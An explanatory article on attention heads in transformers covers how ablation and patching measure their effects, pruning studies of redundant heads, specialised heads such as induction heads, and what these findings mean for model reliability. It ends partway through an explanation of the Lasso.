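# Redundant and specialised attention heads, and what they mean for the reliability of transformers

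## What attention heads do, how their effects are measured, and what reliability means

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Attention heads move information between these vectors. At every position, a head computes how much to read from each earlier token and copies information from those tokens to the current position. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. Larger models have hundreds or thousands.

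Experimenters can switch off many of these heads with little loss of performance, but switching off a few specific ones can disable a whole ability. The spare heads may make a model more reliable, and the specialised ones may make it less reliable, depending on how we measure what a head does and what we mean by reliable.

### One head, step by step

The formulas come from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. Let $x_t$ be the vector at position $t$ when it enters a layer. A head multiplies it by three matrices that the model learned in training:

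$$q_t = W_Q x_t, \qquad k_t = W_K x_t, \qquad v_t = W_V x_t$$

The query $q_t$ works like a search term, the key $k_t$ like the label under which other positions can find this token, and the value $v_t$ is the content they receive if they do. The head compares the query at position $t$ with the key of every position $j$ up to and including $t$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

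$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j' \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. If their components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$, so long vectors produce large scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where gradients, the signals a network learns from, almost vanish. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ counteracts this. Finally the head averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix:

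$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j, \qquad \text{output} = W_O\, o_t$$

In a toy example, the text is "Colosseum is in", each word is one token, and a head computes its output at the position of "in". Its query is (1, 1, 1, 1). The keys are (2, 1, 1, 0) for "Colosseum", (1, −1, 1, −1) for "is" and (1, 1, 0, 0) for "in". The dot products are 4, 0 and 2. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives 2, 0 and 1, and the softmax turns these into weights of about 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. The values, which may be shorter than the keys, are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) in the same token order. Their weighted average is about (2.24, 0.42). If the output matrix turns any pair $(a, b)$ into $(a, b, a-b, 0)$, the head's output is about (2.24, 0.42, 1.82, 0), and most of it comes from "Colosseum".

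In the original design, every head has its own keys and values. Most open-weight models, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, now use grouped-query attention, in which several heads keep separate queries but share one set of keys and values (Go and Park, *PeekKV*, 2026). The example model in *Grouped Query Experts* (2026) has 16 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so each group has two query heads. The purpose of sharing is to speed up text generation by reducing the keys and values that the model must store for all earlier tokens and reread at every step. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) converted a large T5 model to eight groups, which cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds and lowered the average score only from 47.2 to 47.1. Each query head still has its own weights and output, so an experimenter can remove it alone, but altering a shared key or value affects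 every head in the group.

### The residual stream and the direct effect on logits

The vector at each position is called the residual stream. It starts as the token's own embedding, and every head and every feed-forward layer (the layers that process each position separately) adds its output to it. For the heads of one layer:

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \sum_h W_O^{(h)} o_t^{(h)}$$

Vaswani and colleagues wrote this step differently, joining the head outputs end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the two versions are equal, because cutting the large matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum. Most head-level research relies on this identity, since it lets researchers delete or replace one head's term without changing the outputs of the other heads in that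 layer.

After the last layer the model compares the stream with a direction for each word in its vocabulary. The result is a logit, a score for that word as the next token, and a softmax over all logits gives probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, each head has a share in every logit that one can read off directly. Suppose that in the toy case the direction for "Rome" minus the direction for "Paris" is (1, 0, 0.5, 0). The head then contributes 2.24 + 0.91 = 3.15 to the logit difference between the two answers. (Real models rescale the stream first, so the shares add up exactly only if one holds that scale fixed.)

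Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than other measures because components add to it almost linearly. Probability does not change linearly with the logits, so adding 2 to the answer's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

A head's direct effect leaves out everything the head does through later layers. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the pair by raising the logit for "Prize". The head adds nothing to that logit directly, but the completion fails without the head.

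### Ablation

Experimenters find a head's total effect by overwriting its output, which is called ablation, and measuring how the model's performance changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many texts, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another, randomly drawn text. In the toy case, suppose the average output is (1.00, 0.40, 0.60, 0) and the randomly drawn text is about the Louvre, for which the head's output was (−1.00, 0.40, −1.40, 0).

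| Head's output | Contribution to "Rome" over "Paris" | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.15 | none |
| Zero | 0 | 3.15 |
| Mean | 1.30 | 1.85 |
| Resample | −1.70 | 4.85 |

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling give three different importances for the same head on the same prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, explains the gap between the first two by splitting a head's output into a constant part and a part that varies with the input, $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. Zero ablation removes both parts, and later layers may have come to depend on the constant. Mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Resampling replaces $\delta(x)$ with the $\delta$ from a different text, which in the table pushes the output towards Paris.

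Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two kinds of harm deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information the head carried about the input. Spoofing is the damage from the replacement itself, which either makes the model treat the input as a different text or puts it in a state that never occurred in training. To isolate deletion, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm, using GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". On this task, most of the importance measured by the usual methods was an artefact of the replacement. For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% as much loss as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling.

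Mean ablation can also give misleading results, because a mean is informative only if the texts used to compute it resemble the one under test, and open-ended problems differ in length, content and stage of reasoning. In a pilot for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation of five heads that the researchers had linked to reasoning cut a small model's score on competition mathematics from about 60 to about 50. Mean ablation of five comparison heads cut it by about the same amount. The researchers went back to zero ablation, and took a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when the alternative is to remove them entirely.

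Zeroing a head also changes the input to every later layer, which changes where later heads attend. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) separates this change in attention from the other effects of zeroing by recording all attention weights in a run of the intact model and imposing them on a run of the ablated one. Ablation gave similar results with and without the imposed weights.

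Some measurement errors are simple coding mistakes. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the output matrix had mixed the heads, so it removed part of every head's contribution. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the resulting importance scores had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and the two top-five lists had no head in common.

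Huang also warns about scores that are already near their minimum or maximum. GPT-2 small scored 0% on an arithmetic task, so no ablation could lower its score, and 99.5% on the copying task, where removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing its top answer. The log-probability of the right answer still changed on both tasks. By that measure, on examples not used to select them, the top five heads had a mean effect of 0.412, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five. A first run hinted that the top five mattered more for copying than for arithmetic (p = 0.078), but a larger run did not support this (p = 0.274), so the experiment gave no good reason to call them copying heads.

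A large drop that survives such checks shows that the intact model's output depended on the head for the inputs tested. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the head may do nothing, a second head may do the same work, or other parts of the model may change in response to the removal and compensate for it.

### Patching

Patching replaces a head's output with its output from a matched run rather than a random one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. The first processes a clean prompt, say "The Colosseum is in", and stores the head's output. The second processes a corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt with the stored output in place of the head's own. With LD for the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris", the effect is

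$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the clean run gives 4, the corrupted run −4 and the patched run 0, the head restores half of the difference. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so patching can detect only heads that handle *which* landmark it is, not heads that track the language or the fact that the answer is a place. This precision is an advantage over ablation, but it means that a head with no measured effect may still matter for something the two prompts share.

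Researchers can also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one and see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Restoring the answer shows that a head's output was sufficient, given everything else in that run, while breaking it shows that the output was necessary. If either of two heads can deliver the answer alone, corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works, so the breaking test misses both heads but the restoring test finds them. If the answer needs both heads, the breaking test finds them, but restoring one at a time finds neither. A researcher who runs only breaking tests will therefore tend to overlook redundant heads.

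Some studies run both kinds of test. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) follows patching with zero ablation for this reason. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) first showed that changing the outputs of certain heads altered a model's answers predictably, then ablated the heads in order of their scores. The probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. In the control condition, it fell to zero only after nearly all heads were ablated.

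The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much as the choice of replacement does in ablation. Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts in two ways, by swapping a name and by adding random noise to the name's embedding, and the two methods picked out different heads. With noise, a head that helps GPT-2 small detect a repeated name appeared to hurt performance.

Path patching is a finer variant that isolates the effect of one head on a chosen receiver, such as a later head or the logits. In the version described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the experimenter replaces that head's output with its output from the other prompt, holds all other heads at their original values, and recomputes only the receiver and the feed-forward layers between the two.

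### Why attention patterns do not establish cause

An attention weight $\alpha_{t,j}$ gives the share of a value vector in the mix. The vector's effect also depends on what it contains, what the output matrix does with it, and whether any later layer uses the result. A head can therefore put most of its weight on a word that matters little to the prediction. Early work nevertheless often treated attention weights, which are easy to plot, as explanations. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how the field moved from plots to interventions after critics found that very different attention patterns could yield the same prediction.

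The token that receives a high attention weight can also mislead. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a" with a weight of 0.87. The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia into the residual stream at "a". When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The head was responding to a mismatch between countries, which could not be inferred from the words alone. A pattern seen on one task may also be only a fraction of what a head does. Another head, which earlier work had described as measuring the width of a line of text, also linked the two halves of years such as 1776 and the pieces of long words.

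### Three senses of reliability

A model is reliable in one sense if it still works when parts of it are damaged. The obvious way to test this is to ablate parts of the model while keeping the inputs fixed.

An unmodified model can also be reliable in the sense that it keeps performing well when its inputs change, such as when a question is reworded, a document is longer, or a kind of problem was absent from training. Heads affect this kind of reliability too. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports ablations in small models, tested on inputs unlike the training data. Removing one type of head made the models behave less as if they followed a nested, hierarchical rule, and removing another type made them do so more. Scores on familiar inputs would not have shown which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar ones.

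Most users care about the third sense of reliability, that what the model writes is true and faithful to its source. Testing this requires comparing the output with facts about the world or with the source document.

Evidence that a model is reliable in one of these senses is not evidence that it is reliable in another. Suppose ten heads in a model each promote "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. The model gives the same wrong answer even if any one of those heads is removed or the question is reworded. Something close to this happens in real models. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) studies models that take in more than one kind of input, such as images and text, and what they write when those inputs conflict. In all five models tested, removing randomly chosen heads left the hallucination rate on 500 held-out cases close to its original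 level. The rate fell when the researchers removed heads they had identified as driving the errors.

### Hallucinations, and how to score a detector

Hallucination covers two kinds of error. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is a factuality error because it is false, whatever the model's context says. If a report states that a trial enrolled 120 patients and the model's summary gives 210, that is a faithfulness error because the source does not support it. Given a document that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a model could answer "Rome", which is a factuality error, or "Paris", which is a faithfulness error. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict because the context contradicts what the model learned in training.

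To detect hallucinations, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes some of the model's internal values and predicts a property such as whether the answer is correct. A common form is $p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$, where $a$ might be a head's output, $w$ and $b$ are numbers fitted on labelled answers, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A successful probe shows that the internal values contain the information but not that the model uses it, so Huang ranks this evidence below the effect of an intervention.

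The usual score for a probe is ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation. Suppose a probe gives two hallucinated answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It correctly orders five of the six pairs that contain one hallucinated and one correct answer, so its ROC-AUC is 0.83.

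The score measures only ranking and does not account for how common hallucinations are. If 50 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, a detector that catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers raises 40 correct alarms and 190 false ones.

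## Redundant heads: how many can be removed, and what that shows

Researchers call a head redundant for at least three reasons. Removing a dispensable head barely changes the model's measured performance. A duplicate head does nearly the same thing as another head in the intact model. A backup head matters little in the intact model but much more once certain other heads are removed. A head can be redundant in one of these ways but not the others.

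Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit of "Rome" over "Paris", and the rest of the model gives "Paris" a lead of 3. "Rome" leads by 1 overall. The heads are duplicates, but neither is dispensable, because removing either one puts "Paris" ahead by 1. If the rest of the model gave "Paris" a lead of only 1, "Rome" would lead by 3 overall and would stay ahead if either head were removed, but not if both were. Each head would then be dispensable on its own, although neither head has changed.

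A backup head is dispensable while the model is intact, but it is not a duplicate, because it does little until another head fails. *Interpretability in the Wild* reported such heads in GPT-2 small. Some dispensable heads are idle. A head's attention weights always add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to read must still put its weight somewhere, often on the first token. This pattern is known as an attention sink. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes how the value vector at that token is usually very small, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

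### Two pruning studies from 2019

Pruning means removing parts of a trained network, usually to make it smaller or faster. In 2019, two groups pruned attention heads using different methods and got very different results for how many could be removed.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation from English into Russian, German and French. Their transformers had an encoder, which reads the English sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. The encoder had 48 heads, 8 in each of 6 layers. To see which of these heads mattered, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the score of each predicted word back through the network and divides it at every step among the units that contributed to it. In each layer, a few heads received far more of the score than the others.

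Many of the high-scoring heads had recognisable functions. Some put their largest weight on a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time, some linked verbs to their subjects or objects, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. Several heads tracked the same grammatical relation. These heads may be duplicates, although two heads can attend to the same word and copy different information from it.

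The researchers then let further training decide which heads to remove. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_i$ between 0 (closed) and 1 (open) and penalised open gates. A plain count of open gates has no useful gradient, so they made the gates random during training and penalised the probability that each one was open:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i \bigl(1 - P(g_i = 0)\bigr)$$

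The first term is the ordinary translation loss, and a larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. The researchers started from the trained model and kept training the encoder, but they froze the decoder so that it could not compensate for the removed heads. Almost every gate ended up fully open or fully closed, so the researchers could delete the heads whose gates had closed.

On English–Russian text from WMT, a standard translation benchmark, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the BLEU score by 0.15. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. On film subtitles, removing 44 of the 48 heads lowered the score by 0.25.

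The experiment shows how few heads a model can learn to work with, but the 38 removed heads may have been useful before their removal. The remaining heads kept learning, and some took on new work. With 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had heads for every function the researchers had identified. With fewer, heads that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well.

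The extra heads may also have been useful during training. In a further test, Voita and colleagues pruned all three kinds of attention in the model (within the encoder, within the decoder, and from decoder to encoder) from 144 heads to 26. BLEU on WMT fell from 29.6 to 28.90. A model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads reached only 28.41.

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) switched off heads in two trained models without retraining either one. One was an English–French translation model with 6 layers of 16 heads for each kind of attention. The other was BERT, a 2018 model from Google with 12 layers of 12 heads, trained here to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

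They first removed heads one at a time. Of the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder, only 8 changed BLEU significantly when removed (p < 0.01), and 4 of those removals raised it. The largest loss was 0.53, from a starting score of 36.05. With 96 tests at that threshold, about one would look significant by chance.

Next they took one layer at a time and removed every head in it except the best one. For most layers, this barely reduced performance. The exception was the last layer of attention from decoder to encoder, through which the translation model gets information from the source sentence. Reducing that layer to one head lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points.

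This experiment left all the other layers intact each time, so it does not show that a model needs only one head per layer. When Michel and colleagues pruned the whole network at once, they could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads, or 40% of BERT's, before performance dropped sharply. On three other language tasks, they could remove 50% to 60% of BERT's heads.

Retraining probably explains much of the gap between 20% here and the 79% that Voita and colleagues removed. Another reason is that the 79% covers only attention within the encoder, which tolerated pruning well in both studies. Neither number is a general estimate of how many heads are redundant.

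### Removing heads one at a time or many together

One might expect that the safest heads to remove together are those that do the least harm one by one. Michel and colleagues tried this order and compared it with a ranking by the score

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

where $\xi_h$ is a multiplier on the head's output, equal to 1 in the intact model. The score estimates how sensitive the loss $L$ is to a slight change in that head's strength. It gave better results than the measured effects of removing each head, and was faster to compute. But it too rates heads separately, and the effect of removing one head can depend on which others are present. BERT's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and the number of larger sets is far too great to test them all.

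For a single pair, or for two groups, one can measure the dependence directly. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, compares the loss from a joint removal with the sum of the separate losses:

$$\text{interaction} = \Delta_{AB} - (\Delta_A + \Delta_B)$$

The paper treats a negative value as redundancy and a positive one as coupling. Some toy cases, with losses measured in logits, show how these labels can mislead.

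| Pair of heads | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates that each add 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Main head A and full backup B | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Early head A that feeds later head B | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Two idle heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The main head and its backup give a positive value, although most people would call them redundant. Two heads in a chain can give a negative value, although neither can replace the other. Duplicate heads give a value of zero when the effect is measured in logits, but a positive value when it is measured only by whether the answer is right and either head is enough to get it right.

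The clearest result in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* is that removing a set of heads and a set of feed-forward units together from the model AlphaMed-8B did about 24% less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each set alone. The two sets may do overlapping work, or one may provide input to the other. The paper notes that this is a single, unreplicated measurement.

Removing a larger group at once can reveal that a model depends heavily on a small share of its heads. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested models that process both images and text. They showed each model pictures such as a blue strawberry and asked what colour a strawberry usually is, then analysed only the cases where the intact model correctly answered "red". Using patching, they identified the 2.5% to 4.8% of heads that promoted the remembered colour. Zeroing all these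 heads together changed the answer to the colour in the picture in 68% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. When the question was about the colour in the picture, zeroing the same heads changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of answers. Removing the heads together does not show whether every one of them is necessary or whether some can stand in for others.

Removing a small group of heads can also have little effect. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. They help a model predict a block of random tokens when it appears a second time. Removing the five clearest induction heads eliminated only 3.6% of this benefit in GPT-2-large and 4.7% in GPT-2-medium, the two smallest losses, but as much as 63.7% in another model. The size of the loss alone does not show whether other heads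 were already doing the same work or took it over after the removal.

The same ambiguity affects claims that a function is spread across many heads. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that removing single heads had no significant effect on most samples, and infers that many heads share in moving information from the image to the text. Backup heads could produce the same result. The paper's main method therefore removes 75% of the heads at once, to reduce the influence of interactions. The researchers needed fewer heads to account for the model's behaviour when they removed more than half at once.

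### Choosing heads that complement each other

If several heads do similar work, ranking heads by importance may keep all of them and discard a less important head whose work is unique. For example, suppose three heads with importance scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 behave alike, while two heads with scores of 0.3 and 0.2 each do something different. If only three heads can be kept, ranking keeps the three similar ones, while selecting for variety would keep those with scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2.

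Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026), in *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*, built a method on this idea. They first resize each head's attention maps to a fixed grid, so that texts of different lengths are comparable. For every cell of the grid they compute the mean and variance of the attention weight within each class of text, such as very negative or neutral reviews. They then measure how well the cell separates each pair of classes:

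$$JM = 2(1 - e^{-B})$$

$B$, the Bhattacharyya distance, is zero if the two classes have the same mean and variance in that cell and grows as their distributions move apart, so $JM$ runs from 0 to 2. The full list of these values is the head's profile. The method groups heads with similar profiles and keeps the head with the highest gradient score in each group, with at least one head kept per layer. It then applies three rounds of fine-tuning.

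The researchers plot how well separated the groups are against the number of groups, and choose the number at a bend in the curve. This choice depends on the degree of the polynomial they use to smooth the curve, although they present it as automatic. In BERT-large, raising the degree from 2 to 6 cut the share of heads kept from 47.0% to 15.3%.

They tested the method on classifying sentiment (SST-5) and on judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). The strongest competing method was Joint DSP, which simultaneously learns the model's weights and which heads to keep.

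| Model and task | Heads kept | Accuracy, unpruned | Accuracy, complementary heads | Accuracy, Joint DSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, SST-5 | 47.0% | 56.8% | 55.5% | 54.6% |
| BERT-large, SST-5 | 15.3% | 56.8% | 53.3% | 52.2% |
| BERT-base, SST-5 | 18.1% | 53.6% | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| BERT-large, MNLI | 45.7% | 86.5% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| BERT-large, MNLI | 14.8% | 86.5% | 84.0% | 84.5% |
| BERT-base, MNLI | 19.4% | 84.2% | 81.8% | 81.2% |

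The advantage over Joint DSP is modest, and it disappears for BERT-large on MNLI. Two other competing methods fell to about 31% on SST-5 when only 15.3% of the heads remained, but they received no fine-tuning after pruning, so that comparison is weak evidence about the choice of heads. A better test, which Livertovsky and colleagues did not include, would rank heads by gradient score alone, keep the same number and apply the same fine-tuning. Their groups also may not contain true duplicates, because the profiles describe where heads attend and not what they copy.

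The two methods kept substantially different sets of heads. In one representative run on BERT-base, they had only 36 heads in common when each kept 69, and 11 when each kept 26. Their accuracy differed by less than 3 points on average. So quite different sets of heads can support similar performance after retraining, and a head's absence from one successful set does not show that it was useless in the original model. All these results come from BERT on classification tasks, and the researchers leave text generation to future work.

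### What a small average loss can hide

Researchers can still switch off many heads in newer text-generating models with little effect on a benchmark score. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. On average, they could set the outputs of about 12% of the heads to zero and keep accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within 1% of the original. The best sign of an inactive head was usually an output that was small compared with those of other heads in its layer. A search for attention sinks alone would have found fewer than 5%.

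However, they chose which heads to turn off separately for each input. A head might be off for one question and on for the next, so the result does not mean that 12% of the heads could be permanently deleted.

In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) permanently removed the heads that paid the most attention to the first token while the model answered MMLU questions. The table gives the average score on eight multiple-choice tests, and the scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems that take several steps) and HumanEval (writing short programs), before and after they removed 12.5% of the heads.

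| Model | Multiple choice | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8% → 64.1% | 39.2% → 26.3% | 34.8% → 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% → 66.9% | 49.1% → 44.5% | 36.6% → 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9% → 64.3% | 86.1% → 31.7% | 75.0% → 54.3% |

Removing heads from Qwen3-4B cut its GSM8K score by nearly two thirds, even though those heads looked dispensable on the multiple-choice average. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice test only requires choosing among given options, while a single bad step can ruin a mathematics solution.

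Averages can also hide rare failures within a single test. If only 50 of 10,000 questions depend on a head, the model could get all 50 wrong without it and lose at most half a percentage point of accuracy. That loss would be within the 1% tolerance that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used.

A head can be idle on one kind of text and necessary on another, so a test on only one kind can make it look useless. Guo and colleagues first saw this in a one-layer model trained on an artificial language. Most tokens in the language depended on the token before, but after any of three special tokens the model had to copy an earlier one. The model's only head was usually idle, attending to the first token, but became active at the special tokens. The researchers then found a similar head in Llama 2-7B (head 25 in layer 16), which was mostly idle on Wikipedia text and active on computer code from GitHub.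 Zeroing it made the model's predictions clearly worse on code but hardly changed them on Wikipedia.

A head's importance carries over to some extent between similar kinds of data. When Michel and colleagues repeated their single-head removals on test sets from other domains, the effects had a correlation above 0.5 with the original ones, and the heads with the largest effects tended to be the same. This is reassuring about the most important heads but weaker evidence about heads with small effects, which are the candidates for pruning.

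### Whether spare heads are a safety margin

A head can be removable without protecting the model against damage. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) come close to assuming that every removable head does protect it, in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They recorded the size of each head's output while models wrote 100-token answers. For every pair of heads, they estimated how much information the two records shared (redundancy) and how much was available only from both together (synergy). Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell most when they added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of heads, and least when they added it to the redundant heads. They explain this by saying that redundancy provides robustness.

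The experiment shows that the models tolerated damage to the redundant heads, but not that those heads would have helped if something else had failed. The comparison may also partly reflect layer position, because the synergistic heads were mostly in the middle layers and the redundant ones in the early and late layers. The records contain only the size of each head's output, so two heads can count as redundant when their outputs grow and shrink together, even if they write different information.

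A direct test would damage a main head twice, once with the suspected backup present and once with it removed. If the backup protects the model, damaging the main head should do more harm when the backup is absent, which is the positive interaction in the toy table. Removing an idle head would not change that harm. In an intact model, idle heads and backups look alike because both have small outputs and removing either does little harm. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues zeroed inactive heads while the active ones were still working, so their test could not distinguish idle heads from dormant backups.

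## Specialised heads: abilities that depend on a handful of heads

A head is specialised if removing it harms one ability far more than others. An experiment therefore has to test other abilities as well as the one of interest. If removing a head halves a model's score in mathematics, the head may be specialised for mathematics, or the model may now write nonsense on every subject.

The definition does not depend on where the head attends, so an attention pattern that people can interpret is neither necessary nor sufficient for a head to be essential.

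### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-known heads with a readable pattern. If a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr" again, an induction head at the second "Mr" attends to "Dursley" and raises its logit. The induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it. The vector at "Dursley" therefore records that "Mr" came just before. The induction head's query at the second "Mr" matches that record, so the head attends to "Dursley".

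Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads drive most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured this improvement as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Early in training, the difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, just as induction heads formed. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers did not run ablations on their large models, so their evidence there is mainly correlational.

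*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples in a prompt illustrate. The study ablated heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and used a more common measure of in-context learning, the accuracy on a new question after ten worked examples. Some heads score highly as both kinds, so Yin and Steinhardt removed the top heads of one kind while sparing the top 2% of the other. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, whereas removing function-vector heads still reduced it a lot.

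The result was the opposite on Olsson and colleagues' measure. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The same heads can therefore look specialised for in-context learning or nearly irrelevant to it, depending on which of two quantities the term refers to.

Induction heads matter for tasks that consist of finding repeated patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing all of them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing on artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but still beat chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect. Removing only the five clearest induction heads can have very little effect,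 so the ability may depend on the whole group more than on its most typical members.

Even simple repetition needs heads that do different things. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, compared saved copies of small Pythia models from just before and just after each model learned to complete a repeated sequence. When they imposed the attention weights of the later copy's 16 most influential heads on the earlier copy, it recovered most of the difference in performance. The 16 included a head that attends to the previous token and one that copies, and the model needed both. An ability that depends on several heads may therefore fail if any one of them does.

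### Finding the heads that an ability depends on

Researchers can look for specialised heads without guessing what the heads do. Removing each head in turn and rerunning the test takes 1,024 runs for a model with 1,024 heads. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) needed as few as 100 runs in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They removed a different random group of heads in each run, recorded the accuracy, and then worked out which heads best explained the drops in accuracy.

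In a toy example, a model has six heads, A to F, and answers 80% of questions correctly when intact. Four runs each remove three heads.

| Run | Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 40% |
| 2 | A, D, E | 80% |
| 3 | B, D, F | 50% |
| 4 | C, E, F | 70% |

There was no loss in run 2, so the simplest assumption is that A, D and E do not matter. In the other runs, B and C together then account for a loss of 40 points, B and F for 30, and C and F for 10. The only solution is that B accounts for 30 points, C for 10 and F for none.

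The general form is

$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \varepsilon$$

where $y$ lists the accuracy in each run and $\beta_0$ is the accuracy of the intact model. $\Phi$ is a table with one row per run and one column per head, which holds a 1 where that run removed that head and a 0 elsewhere. The unknown $x$ lists the change in accuracy that each head's removal causes, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the sum leaves unexplained. In the toy case, $x = (0, -30, -10, 0, 0, 0)$.

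Four runs cannot settle six unknowns without a further assumption. The same accuracies would result if A, C and F each cost 10, B cost 20, and removing E *raised* accuracy by 10. Bair and colleagues assume that few heads matter for any one task, and use a method called the Lasso, which favours solutions with small total effects:

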